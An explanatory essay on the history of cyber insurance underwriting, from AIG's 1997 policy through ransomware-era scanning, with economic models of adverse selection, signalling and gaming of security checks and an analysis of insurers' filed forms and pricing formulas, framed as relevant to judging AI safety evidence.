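# What cyber insurers learned moving from questionnaires to technical attestation, and what it implies for AI risk

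## How insurers have judged computer security since 1997

Cyber insurance covers businesses against losses involving computers and data, such as break-ins, stolen customer records, viruses, extortion and, in many policies, plain outages. AIG, a large American insurer, launched what most accounts treat as the first such policy in April 1997. Like any insurer, it had to decide whom to cover, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting. Underwriters of house and car insurance can use decades of claims records. No such record existed for companies' computers, the threat kept changing, and applicants knew far more about their own defences than the insurer did. Much of the history of cyber insurance since then consists of attempts to close that gap in knowledge. Insurers who now cover AI systems face a similar gap, and so does anyone who has to judge an AI company's evidence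 that its systems are safe.

### Cover, price and loss

A company pays a premium for cover that usually lasts one year. The insurer pays for listed kinds of loss, up to a limit, after the company has borne an initial amount itself, called the retention or deductible. For lost business, the deductible is often a length of time. Woods and Wolff note in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* that standard policies typically pay only for outages of eight hours or longer.

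First-party cover pays the policyholder's own losses, such as lost income during an outage, the cost of restoring data, a ransom, or the letters it must send to customers whose records it has lost. Third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes others after lawsuits and regulators' penalties, as well as its legal defense. *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy*, Talesh's 2022 review of Wolff's book on the market, traces the separate cyber policy largely to the courts. Companies first claimed for hacking under their general liability and property policies, but judges routinely sided with insurers who refused to pay, so companies that wanted protection had to buy it separately. Early rulings were mixed, however. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, lists an Arizona case from 2000 in which the court treated the loss of programming in a computer's memory as physical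 damage, which traditional policies cover.

Whether an insurer makes money depends on how many claims arrive, what they cost and what it charged. Take 1,000 companies that each pay $10,000, so that the insurer collects $10 million. If 20 of them claim, the claim frequency is 2 per cent. If those claims cost $200,000 on average, that average is the claim severity, and the insurer pays out $4 million. Claims costs divided by premiums give the loss ratio:

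loss ratio = claim frequency × claim severity ÷ average premium = 0.02 × $200,000 ÷ $10,000 = 40 per cent

The other 60 per cent has to cover salaries, brokers' commissions and any profit. Some published ratios include defence costs (the fees of the policyholder's lawyers) and others don't. If those fees had come to another $1 million here, the ratio for the same year would be 40 per cent without them and 50 per cent with them.

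Each term in the ratio can change independently. If criminals double the average claim, the ratio rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If better security then halves the number of claims, it falls back to 40. If instead a rival forces the insurer to cut its price by a quarter, the ratio rises from 40 to 53 per cent, although nobody's security has changed. Such price cuts are characteristic of a soft market, when cover is plentiful and cheap and insurers compete for customers. In a hard market, which usually follows heavy losses, cover is scarce and expensive, and insurers can ask awkward questions.

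### The kinds of evidence

The underwriter wants to know about the applicant's controls, meaning security measures such as backups, prompt patching (installing software makers' fixes for known flaws) and multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires users to log in with a second proof of identity besides their password.

An insurer that cannot judge a company's security faces two problems. The first is adverse selection: if the insurer cannot tell careless applicants from careful ones, the careless tend to buy more cover at a price that is too low for them. The second is moral hazard, because any company may take less care once it is insured. Majuca and colleagues point out that an insurer seldom needs to revise its investment in screening applicants, but may have to monitor their behaviour continually once they are insured. How quickly evidence goes out of date therefore matters as much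 as its initial quality.

The table runs from the evidence that rests most on the applicant's word to the evidence that rests on it least.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What it costs | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: the applicant's own answers, unchecked | The applicant | Staff time | Out of date with the first change; the next form usually comes a year later |
| Signed attestation: a self-report that an officer signs and that can void the policy if false | The applicant | Staff time and legal exposure | As fast as any self-report |
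| Outside scan: a check of internet-facing systems without access to the network | The insurer or a scoring firm | Little per company | Within days, but the insurer can repeat it at will |
| Inside data: settings or activity data from within the company's systems, with its consent | A cloud or security supplier | Little, once someone has built the connection | Hardly at all while the data keep flowing |
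| Hands-on examination: specialists inspect the premises, test the network and question staff | An outside security firm | Tens of thousands of dollars around 2000 | From the day the examiners leave |

Scans, inside data and examinations count as technical attestation because a measurement or an independent examiner stands behind them. A signature alone does not make a form technical attestation. When American insurers began to insist on MFA in 2021 and 2022, they had applicants sign forms called attestations, but these were still self-report. An officer stated that the company used MFA, and the form required no login test. The signature made a false answer riskier, since an insurer that discovers one can seek rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed. Insurers were already using legal warnings to deter false answers in the early 2000s, when, according to Majuca and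 colleagues, forms carried a notice that knowingly false answers were a crime in many states.

The order is rough at the upper end. A company cannot easily fake what outsiders can see from the internet, but it chooses which accounts to connect to an insurer's data feed. Inside data cover much more of the company, though, and scans produce errors of their own. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), a think-tank paper funded by the cyber insurer Coalition, takes two examples from an interview study with 60 people in the trade. A scan will mark a company down for running a deliberately weak decoy machine to catch intruders, and a scan of the company's own systems will miss data it has handed to a careless supplier. Companies can also game every kind of evidence by improving what the insurer measures without reducing the risk.

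Insurers began with technical checks, dropped most of them as the market softened, and brought them back only after ransomware had cost them a great deal of money.

### Early insurers looked closely

In the mid-1990s, Steven Haase was an insurance broker in Atlanta whose clients included the company that invented online banking. His clients had insurance for vehicles, property and directors' liability, but not for their data. Haase recalled that no insurer wanted the business, partly because nobody had a good method for preventing the losses (Wells 2018, *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now*). Then a friend who ran a division of AIG mentioned having orders to create a new product that year. Haase and his friend launched the Internet Security Liability Policy on 15 April 1997 at a convention in Honolulu.

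The standard policy cost $2,500 a year and covered up to $250,000 in legal costs and settlements over stolen card data. The premium fell to $1,875 if the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), a private certifier, had audited and certified the website. According to Berg, in *Is your web site secure?*, the site's manager filled in worksheets, NCSA staff then tried to break in remotely, and a representative visited to inspect the physical security. At least two random spot checks a year followed, which gave some protection against the certificate going out of date. The first cyber policy therefore already tied its price to a technical attestation.

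AIG's discount was worth $625, while NCSA's fees started at $8,500 a year for one server, so the discount looks less like an incentive. Companies would have bought the audit to reassure their customers, which is how NCSA sold it, and not to get the discount. AIG could then give credit for a check that someone else had paid for. The standard was also not very exact. One criterion was that a site "be resistant to net-based attacks", and a critic who annotated a copy of Berg's article mocked how vague that was.

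Insurers had little data on which to base their prices. Woods and Wolff quote Ty Sagalow, who ran AIG's internet business, on how the company estimated losses from an attack that shuts down a website. It used fire as an analogy, asked some technology executives how often sites would go down and for how long, and arrived at what Sagalow called "a complete guess". Without a claims history, insurers relied on examining applicants. Majuca and colleagues describe how applicants filled in forms of about 250 questions and attached their written security policy, the results of any intrusion test and the résumés of senior officers. Specialists then reviewed the building, hiring procedures and disaster recovery plans, and probed the network from outside. Hiscox, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, also looked at the security of the applicant's internet provider. One insurer estimated in 2000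 that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses.

The contracts also set conditions on security after the examination. Policies from AIG, Lloyd's and Haase's own firm all excluded losses that resulted from a failure to make backups or maintain security. The Lloyd's policy required the insured company to keep its security at least as good as it was on the day the policy began.

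J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, a Michigan firm with eight employees, tried to base its prices directly on its security examinations. eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001) reported that the firm had begun to charge 5 to 15 per cent more to clients who ran their internet operations on Microsoft's Windows NT. John Wurzler, the founder, drew on 400 security assessments of small and midsize businesses over three years. They mostly pointed to staffing problems. Administrators of Windows systems had less training and changed jobs more often, with turnover that could exceed 33 per cent a year, and patches went uninstalled. A policy on lost revenue cost about $4,000 per $1 million of cover, so the surcharge added $200 to $600.

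AIG and the broker Aon declined to follow. An Aon director argued that NT was one factor among many and that firewalls could make up for it. That summer Wurzler added a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for Microsoft's web server software, just before the Code Red worm spread through it. *Hack insurer adds Microsoft surcharge* (Bryce, 2001) also reported that clients could get a lower rate by showing that their administrators followed good practice, which fits the idea that the software was a proxy for how well it was maintained. An executive at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, replied that no actuarial tables yet existed to justify different rates. The objection was fair, because a surcharge needs a record of claims and the four hundred assessments recorded only security. Wurzler said that clients on NT suffered more downtime from hacking, but neither report gives a count.

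Some other early discounts were based on even less evidence. In the same month, AIG offered up to 10 per cent off to clients who installed a device that its maker, Invicta Networks, claimed nobody could hack, though the device was too new to have a loss record.

It is unclear whether the close examination reduced losses. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover around the turn of the century at a loss ratio of 11 per cent, which made the business very profitable. Woods and Wolff, who report the figure, don't say whether it includes defence costs. High prices and a small number of attackers could also explain such a low ratio, and nobody seems to have compared examined with unexamined policyholders.

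### Competition shortened the forms

The retreat began within about three years of the first policy. *Hacking It* (Banham, 2000) found that insurers still required an audit by an outside security firm, which cost the applicant $20,000 to $25,000 before any premium. AlphaTrust, an electronic signature company in Dallas, said it would have commissioned the analysis anyway. Milliman & Robertson, a firm of consulting actuaries, chose to go without cover because of the $25,000 bill and the list of requirements.

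Meanwhile, new insurers were entering the market. A large company that had paid $45,000 to $50,000 for $1 million of cover a year earlier could now get it for $15,000 to $25,000, and the audit became the obvious thing to cut. Insuredotcom.com, an underwriter in Seattle, replaced the audit with a free online questionnaire of up to 250 questions that sorted applicants into 30 risk classes. Its president told Banham, "We decided an onerous underwriting strategy was scaring off buyers." The finance chief at Milliman & Robertson agreed to fill in the questionnaire.

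By the summer of 2000, AIG had switched to three levels of assessment: an online application with a conditional quote within two days, then a security questionnaire with a remote check by a technology partner, then the full physical examination. These cover most of the kinds of evidence insurers use today. Haase objected at the time that a remote scan misses the human element, and compared it to the many fires that break out in buildings with sprinklers because someone has shut the sprinklers off.

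For a while, insurers still offered the examination free to their largest customers to win their business. eWeek's *Youre Covered* (2001) reported that in early 2001 AIG offered to pay for it when an applicant sought $5 million or more of cover, and let the applicant keep the findings even if it bought nothing. Wurzler, who required monthly security checkups from policyholders, warned that a single free assessment could create a false sense of security. A later article in CFO magazine found that assessment fees were falling across the market.

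Swartz (2003), in *Firms' hacking-related insurance costs soar*, described insurers "overwhelmed with hacking-related claims" who were removing such losses from general liability policies. Insurers had not priced those policies for hacking. This pushed companies towards separate cyber cover, where business remained good.

Demand then grew because of new breach notification laws. California passed one in 2002, requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had leaked, and by 2007 more than half the American states had similar laws. A breach now meant investigators, notification letters and lawsuits. The American cyber insurance market grew from under $100 million in 2002 to about $500 million in 2011 and $1.5 billion in 2015, according to estimates that Mauro and Grossman collect. In their application forms and price formulas, insurers came to focus on how many records a company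 held, since the legal bill depended on that number, and much less on how well the company protected them.

Woods and Wolff describe the result as a race to the bottom, in which companies bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and demanded the fewest controls. Some large customers got cover after a phone call. In 2015 Ola Sage, who ran a small business, told a United States Senate subcommittee about renewing her company's policy. The company had spent the year adopting the national cybersecurity framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. On the renewal form, the insurer asked whether anything had changed in the company's network security and, if so, whether it had suffered a breach. The form had no space to report an improvement. The insurer raised the premium by 12 per cent because the company's revenue had grown.

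Competition was probably not the only cause. Talesh's review stresses that insurers could not scale up rigorous audits. An insurer cannot spend $20,000 examining a customer who will pay $5,000 a year, so as insurers moved towards smaller companies, hands-on examination would have disappeared from most policies in any market, hard or soft. Competition better explains why so little replaced it, and why insurers also examined large companies lightly, even though their premiums could have covered the expense. Years of low losses also put little pressure on insurers to look more closely. One insurer justified its prices to regulators by saying that it had not had a single claim in three years.

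### Ransomware brought the checks back

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it. From about 2018, ransomware was the largest source of cyber claims. The old way of judging risk no longer worked well, because the number of customer records a company held hardly mattered any more. A small manufacturer with no consumer data could lose weeks of production. Its risk now depended heavily on whether it had working backups and well-protected logins, which insurers had stopped asking about.

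Mauro and Grossman report that the average loss ratio of American cyber insurers rose from 41 per cent in 2015 to 66.9 per cent in 2020, though they do not specify defence costs. Premiums jumped and exclusions multiplied as the market hardened. Insurers first responded by relying on expert judgement about which controls ought to matter. One insurer quoted by Woods and Wolff had overhauled its approach to ransomware after the losses of 2020, and said that the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

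Insurers built that judgement into their questionnaires. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank whose work Mauro and Grossman draw on, found through interviews that the questionnaires grew longer and more technical from early 2021. Insurers reportedly made cover conditional on MFA and on endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. For large companies, the assessment could again include site visits, interviews and inspection of hardware. Insurers might still ask small companies as few as four questions, because a long form could drive them away.

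Several young technology companies got round that problem by basing their underwriting on outside scans. Coalition, At-Bay, Cowbell and Corvus are the best known in the United States. They set themselves up as managing general agents (MGAs), which select and price risks on behalf of an insurer that supplies the licence and bears most of the loss. According to Woods and Wolff, the MGA asks for a company's email domain instead of a long manual form, finds the systems connected to it and scans them automatically. The method suits small businesses, which tend to run the same standard products, so thousands of them can be compared. It is less suited to large companies, which have custom-built networks and are too few to train a model on. Established insurers hired such firms to underwrite for them, or bought them outright.

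Cheap scans also let an MGA check its policyholders again mid-year and warn those who have left open an entry point that ransomware gangs use. One MGA credited such warnings with a 65 per cent fall in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The figure is the firm's own, and Woods and Wolff repeat it without comparing the warned companies with others that received no warning.

Insurers began to get data from inside customers' systems through cloud companies, which hosted a growing number of businesses. Google Cloud announced its Risk Protection Program in March 2021. A customer runs a tool that compares its cloud settings with the CIS Benchmarks, a widely used set of recommended configurations. It can then send the report to a partner insurer, which offers a policy reserved for Google Cloud customers. An insurer with this kind of access could check whether MFA is switched on, adjust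 the premium to match, and check again at any time. Woods and Wolff describe this more as a possibility than as an established practice. At first, the program was open only to American companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion.

Many insurers that receive data from cloud or security suppliers still require customers to fill in a questionnaire. Woods and Wolff say this is likely because software cannot easily observe how a company governs its security, and because written answers are more useful than scan results when a disputed claim goes to court.

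## What economic theory predicts when insurers verify security

Economists worked out most of the theory behind security checks long before anyone sold cyber insurance. Their models, mainly of used cars, jobs and health insurance, simplify heavily and are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. They explain why careful companies should want insurers to check them, and why a check can lose its value once money depends on the result.

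### Careful firms pay for careless ones

The usual starting point is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so all cars sell at one price. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, so the average car is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

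Akerlof used the same argument to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are those most certain that they will need it. This raises the average claim, so insurers have to raise the premium again.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for cyber cover. 800 are safe, with a 2 per cent chance each year of a $250,000 claim (defence costs included), and 200 are risky, with a 10 per cent chance. The expected annual loss is $5,000 for a safe firm, $25,000 for a risky one and $9,000 on average. An insurer that aims for a 60 per cent loss ratio and cannot tell them apart charges everyone $9,000 ÷ 0.6 = $15,000. If it could identify the safe firms, it would charge them about $8,300. Some safe firms will decide that $15,000 is too much. If half of the safe firms leave, the average expected loss among the remaining applicants rises to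 about $11,700 and the price to about $19,400, which drives out more safe firms.

Insurers can also compete on how much cover they offer. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that a single policy for everybody cannot last. A rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price per dollar. Safe firms switch to it, while risky firms keep the original policy because they value the extra cover more, so the first insurer loses money. There may be no stable outcome, but if there is one, insurers sell two policies. Risky firms buy full cover at a price that reflects their own risk, and safe firms buy a cheaper policy with so little cover that risky firms don't want it.

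Safe firms can lose most of their cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that insurers just break even, so a risky firm in this example would pay $25,000 to insure the full $250,000 loss. Suppose each firm is worth $1 million and has logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion in which each halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. A policy sold at the safe firms' fair price of 2 cents per dollar of cover can then insure only about $31,000 of the loss before risky firms start to prefer it. Risky firms gain nothing from this limit, because they would get the same policy at the same price if there were no safe firms.

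In the 1976 model, no stable outcome exists when risky customers are few, because an insurer can then draw everyone away from the two separate policies by offering a single one. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that a stable outcome always exists if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. In that outcome, everyone buys the same pooled policy, and risky customers buy extra cover to become fully insured. Safe customers still pay for the risky ones, now through the pooled price.

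Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that these classic models let customers differ in only one way, despite evidence that several differences matter. In cyber insurance, a company may want a lot of cover because its security is poor or because its board is cautious. A cautious board probably also spends more on security, so adverse selection may be weaker than the classic models imply.

Majuca and colleagues applied the 1976 model to cyber insurance and concluded that assessing applicants before selling them a policy solves the problem by letting low-risk firms set themselves apart. On this account, careful companies should welcome the assessment. However, the conclusion assumes that the assessment is accurate and that applicants can do little to change its result.

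### What an imperfect scan is worth

Suppose the insurer now has an outside scan that flags 70 per cent of the risky firms and 10 per cent of the safe ones (these rates are invented). It flags 140 risky firms and 80 safe ones, and the average expected loss across these 220 firms is about $17,700. The 780 firms that pass include 60 risky ones and have an average expected loss of about $6,540. At a 60 per cent loss ratio, a firm that passes pays a premium of about $10,900 and a flagged firm pays about $29,500.

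Most safe firms save about $4,100 a year compared with the common price of $15,000, even though the scan misses almost a third of the risky applicants. But the premium nearly doubles for the 80 safe firms that the scan flags by mistake.

A flagged firm can save about $18,600, the gap between the two prices, by passing the next scan. Whether this makes the scan less informative depends on how much passing costs different firms. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the condition. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold level of education and 1 to everyone else.

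Reaching the education threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers won't find that worthwhile if the threshold is above 1, and more productive workers will if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education in this example teaches nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Raising the threshold within this range costs the more productive workers more without giving the employer any more information, so a market may settle on a needlessly expensive signal.

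By the same logic, the scan will keep distinguishing risky firms from safe ones only if passing costs a risky firm more than $18,600 a year and a safe firm less. That might hold for a control that takes competent staff to run every day, because a badly managed firm would first have to hire them, but it won't hold for closing one exposed login page, which costs any firm about the same. Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices such as age, which they cannot. A firm's industry is close to an index. Nearly everything a scan records is a signal, so a scoring method that worked on firms unaware of it may work less well once they know what raises their scores.

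### Rewarding what the insurer can measure

Companies have limited time and money for security, so a discount for one kind of work can take effort away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the theory using the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. They may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing. The paper also mentions a case of cheating, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own rating.

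Their model gives a rule for how strongly to reward the measured task when nobody can measure the other one. If risk plays no part, it comes to:

best reward = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × amount of it displaced)

Suppose an extra hour spent securing internet-facing systems, which the insurer can see, prevents $300 of losses, and an hour spent testing backups prevents $500. If each extra hour on internet-facing systems takes half an hour away from backups, the insurer should reward it with $300 − $250 = $50. If it takes away more than 36 minutes, any reward increases total losses. But one kind of work may also make the other easier. For example, a company that lists all its machines to prepare for a scan may then find it easier to back them up, and the reward should then be higher than $300.

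Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best reward for measured performance can be zero. They give the example of a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is hard to measure. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and effort spent on one leaves less for the other, the customer should pay a flat fee. Applied directly to insurance, this would rule out discounts for good scan results wherever controls the scans don't measure are essential.

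But an insurer also uses a scan to judge which applicants are risky, which the builder's customer in the model does not have to do. Pricing cover by the result rewards applicants for passing, whether or not the insurer intends it. The insurer can limit the damage by making the neglected work a condition of cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that constraints can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess, and the early policies' exclusion of losses from missing backups was one such constraint.

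Goodhart's law is a looser, better-known version of the problem. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For an insurer, the regularity is the link between scan results and claims.

The example shows how much a broken link could cost. In it, half of the 140 firms flagged as risky now act to get the lower price, and the insurer still charges everyone who passes $10,900.

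| What the 70 firms do | Firms that pass | Risky firms among them | Expected loss per firm that passes | Loss ratio, defence costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 780 | 60 | $6,540 | 60% |
| Fix only what the scan detects | 850 | 130 | $8,060 | 74% |
| Become as secure as the safe firms | 850 | 60 | $6,410 | 59% |

In both of the last two cases, the insurer sees 70 more companies pass the scan. If they have only gamed it, they claim as often as before but each pays $18,600 less in premiums. If the insurer also covers the flagged firms, its overall loss ratio would rise from 60 to about 66 per cent. If the 70 companies have really reduced their risk, the ratio would fall to about 55 per cent.

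The difference will show up in claims only slowly. The price of $10,900 allows for about 22 claims a year from 850 firms, and gaming raises the expected number to about 27. If claims are independent, chance alone would produce 27 or more in roughly one year in six, so a single bad year is only weak evidence of gaming. The employer in Spence's model, who corrects its beliefs as it watches new workers perform, gets much faster feedback.

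Once the insurer notices, it has to charge about $13,400 to get back to 60 per cent. The safe firms' saving from the scan then falls from $4,100 to less than $1,600. Akerlof made a similar point about dishonesty in general, which drives away honest trade as well as losing buyers money.

### Whether checking makes firms safer

Insurers also hope that security checks will counter moral hazard. Majuca and colleagues argue that insurance can lead companies to spend more on security if the insurer can observe how carefully a company manages security and ties the premium to it. Where the insurer cannot observe this well, the retention still gives the company a reason to avoid losses.

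*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) models this formally and reaches a less hopeful result. A company chooses how much effort to put into security. More effort lowers both its average loss and the uncertainty around that loss, with diminishing returns. Before selling a policy, the insurer obtains a score equal to the company's true effort plus random error. It charges a base premium minus a discount for each point of the score, and pays a chosen share of any loss.

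More accurate security scores always increase the insurer's profit. They also increase the insured company's effort on security, under a mathematical condition on how losses respond to effort. Yet a company whose security affects only itself never makes more effort with insurance than without it, even if the score is perfectly accurate. An uninsured company spends on security partly to lower its average loss and partly because it fears a very bad year. Insurance covers losses in such a year, so the second reason weakens or disappears.

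The size of the effect depends on the assumed parameters. Suppose the average loss is 1/e and its variance is 1/e², where e is the company's effort, each unit of effort costs 1, and the risk-aversion coefficient is 2. The company chooses an effort of 1.52 when uninsured and 0.87 under the best policy that uses no security score. A score that measures effort perfectly raises it only to 1.00. Checking makes insured companies more careful than they would be without it, which is consistent with part of Majuca and colleagues' claim, but this company is still less careful than it was before it bought insurance.

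The result can change when companies' security affects one another, for example when an intruder can get from a supplier's network into a customer's. Each company then spends too little on security, since others get some of the benefit. An insurer that covers two such companies can use the score to require more effort from each, and each benefits in return from the other's better protection. Khalili and colleagues describe this as selling commitment. With perfect scores, total effort can rise above its level without insurance, provided that losses fall quickly enough as effort increases and the two companies face similar costs. Insurance never raises total effort if the scores are worthless.

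These findings rest on generous assumptions. The model has a single insurer, which knows how risk-averse each customer is. Errors in the security score are random, so companies cannot game it. Most other models are pessimistic as well. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a review of this literature, found that in most papers insurance adds no incentive for self-protection, and that companies may buy it instead of investing in security. The review describes this as a possible reason for regulation, such as fines or minimum levels of investment.

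### Why a competing insurer may check too little

An insurer that doesn't check security should lose money when a competitor does. If one insurer scans applicants and a rival charges everybody $15,000 without asking anything, the 780 firms that pass the scan go to the first insurer for $10,900 and the 220 flagged firms go to the rival. Those 220 firms cost the rival about $17,700 each, including defence costs, so its loss ratio is 118 per cent.

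This holds only if the check is cheap and quick for applicants. A safe firm saves $4,100 by passing, so it will go to the rival rather than pay $20,000 for an audit, the price in 2000, or spend weeks filling in a form. The rival then gets an ordinary mix of customers and can survive, while the careful insurer has few left. The effect is stronger when attacks are rarer. If every firm's chance of a claim fell by three quarters, the saving would fall to about $1,000, and even a moderately tedious questionnaire could drive away an insurer's best applicants. This fits the low-loss years after 2000, when insurers shortened their forms.

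A cheap scan avoids most of that inconvenience, but rivals can use what the insurer learns from it. Anyone who sees an offer of $10,900 can infer that the company passed. A rival can then offer $10,500 without paying for a scan, while the insurer that paid must recover the cost from the customers it keeps. Rothschild and Stiglitz describe a related effect, in which a new insurer profits from the information implicit in other insurers' policies and makes those policies lose money. If insurers expect rivals to copy them, they will spend less on checking than would be worthwhile for the market as a whole.

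It is less clear how easily rivals can copy. Skeoch and Ioannidis (2024) note in *The barriers to sustainable risk transfer in the cyber-insurance market* that insurers cannot directly see the contents of each other's portfolios. A rival might learn a company's quote from that company's broker, but not the claims history that shows which scan results matter. An insurer with such a history could keep its advantage for some time.

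Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, see many portfolios. Skeoch and Ioannidis cite commercial estimates that cyber insurers pass on up to 45 per cent of their premiums to reinsurers. An insurer that also passes on 45 per cent of its losses keeps only 55 per cent of the savings from better checks, unless the reinsurer rewards those checks with better terms. The reinsurer may find it hard to do so because it knows less than the insurer about the quality of the customers. Adverse selection then arises again between the insurer and the reinsurer.

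Some losses also take years to emerge. Skeoch and Ioannidis cite the hotel chain Marriott, where an attack that began in 2014 went unnoticed until September 2018 and led to one of the largest cyber claims so far. Until such claims arrive, an insurer that asks few questions can report a lower loss ratio than its customers' security justifies, and more careful competitors have to match its prices or lose business.

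## What application forms, price filings and underwriters reveal

In theory, an insurer should measure security and charge risky companies more. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether insurers do this, because most treat their methods as trade secrets. But an insurer that sells in a US state's regulated market must file its policy wording, application form and premium formula, and the public can read these filings. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California. Many were incomplete, but they yielded 34 different questionnaires and 69 different pricing formulas. The filings date from 2007 to 2017, before the worst ransomware losses, and exclude the less regulated "surplus" market, which some in the trade believe accounts for a sizeable share of cyber policies.

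### Questions on the forms

The median questionnaire had 26 questions, and the longest had almost 70. Insurers asked about much the same topics. The first three forms that Romanosky and colleagues read contained 78 per cent of the 118 topics they eventually found. Fifty-one of the 118 topics concerned policies and procedures, 35 the business and its data, 21 technology and 11 legal compliance.

Insurers mainly wanted to know what sensitive data a company held and how much of it. Some asked detailed questions about card payments, such as whether the applicant hid all but the last four digits of a card number. Few asked about the company's network, and those that did wanted little more than the number of computers or internet addresses. Questions about two-factor authentication, the usual form of MFA, were among the less common technical ones. Only one insurer asked about the security budget.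 Insurers that asked about a company's security policy checked that it existed, and sometimes that a lawyer had reviewed it, but not what it contained.

Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, compared 24 British and American forms, found on the web and dated 2008 to 2016, with two published security standards. One was ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard, and the other was the Critical Security Controls, a more technical list from the Center for Internet Security. Insurers concentrated on controls against losses that they would have to pay for themselves, such as backups, encryption and defences against malicious software. They paid less attention to secure settings and to inventories of hardware and software, although a company needs to know which machines it has in order to patch them. Even where a question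 and a control covered the same subject, the insurer could ask for less. ACE, a large insurer, asked whether applicants required passwords of at least seven characters, while the Critical Security Controls called for more than 14.

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, repeated the exercise with 68 newer forms, the last of them from early 2023. They compared the forms with three standards, including the NIST framework and Cyber Essentials, the British government's short list of basic controls. They found reasonable coverage overall, but gaps in governance, incident response and recovery. These gaps are consistent with the earlier American count, in which policies and procedures were the largest group of topics, because that count compared them with the other questions on the forms, while Adriko and Nurse compared them with standards that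 require much more.

Both studies relied on forms that were publicly available online, so they missed any phone call or visit that followed. They also treated the standards as best practice. An insurer might reasonably leave out a recommended control that has little to do with claims, though few insurers had the claims data to identify such controls.

People in the trade describe a sharp change since the rise of ransomware, but application forms probably grew less than their accounts suggest. Jason Rebholz, the head of security at Corvus, told IT Brew that applicants could once nearly secure cover by confirming that they had antivirus software and a firewall. All but the smallest businesses now face at least 25 to 50 detailed questions, but the median form that insurers filed before 2018 already had 26.

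Longer forms still depend on the applicant's word, and they mostly record whether a control exists. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 90-minute focus group with 12 professionals based in Britain, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. AXIS, an insurer, sponsored the research. One participant described a company that could truthfully report that it trained its staff while they failed more and more simulated phishing tests. Others wanted to know whether applicants ever tested their backups. Crude wording can also penalise a careful company. A company that hires people to attack its network every month may feel obliged to answer no if the insurer asks whether it does so "on a quarterly basis".

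Insurers would struggle to get better answers about whether controls work. A participant pointed out that this information could embarrass the security managers who supply it, because it would reflect on their performance.

### Factors in the price

Romanosky and colleagues sorted the 69 pricing formulas into four types.

| What changes the premium | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the company: one rate for all | 15 |
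| A broad hazard group | 4 |
| Size, industry, claims history and amount of cover, but not security | 11 |
| The same factors, plus answers to security questions | 39 |

Security therefore affected the price in 57 per cent of the formulas. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides on the same project, give worked examples. One insurer with a flat rate assumed that a customer had a 0.20 per cent chance each year of a computer attack, at an average cost of $49,800. It then reserved 35 per cent of the premium for profit:

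premium = 0.002 × $49,800 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $153

A California insurer asked applicants for liability cover whether they had a written security policy and whether they reviewed it at least once a year. Two yeses multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, one by 0.95 to 1.05, and none by 1.10 to 1.20, with the underwriter choosing a figure within the range. On a base premium of $10,000, a company that answered yes to both questions would therefore pay $2,000 to $4,000 less than one that answered no to both. That difference is large, but the answers are a weak signal in Spence's sense, because a badly run company can write a policy almost as cheaply as a well-run one.

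Several such factors together can make a large difference to the premium. The slides include another California formula, with separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment card controls. If each ranged from 0.80 to 1.20, an applicant rated worst on all three would pay about 3.4 times as much as one rated best on all three.

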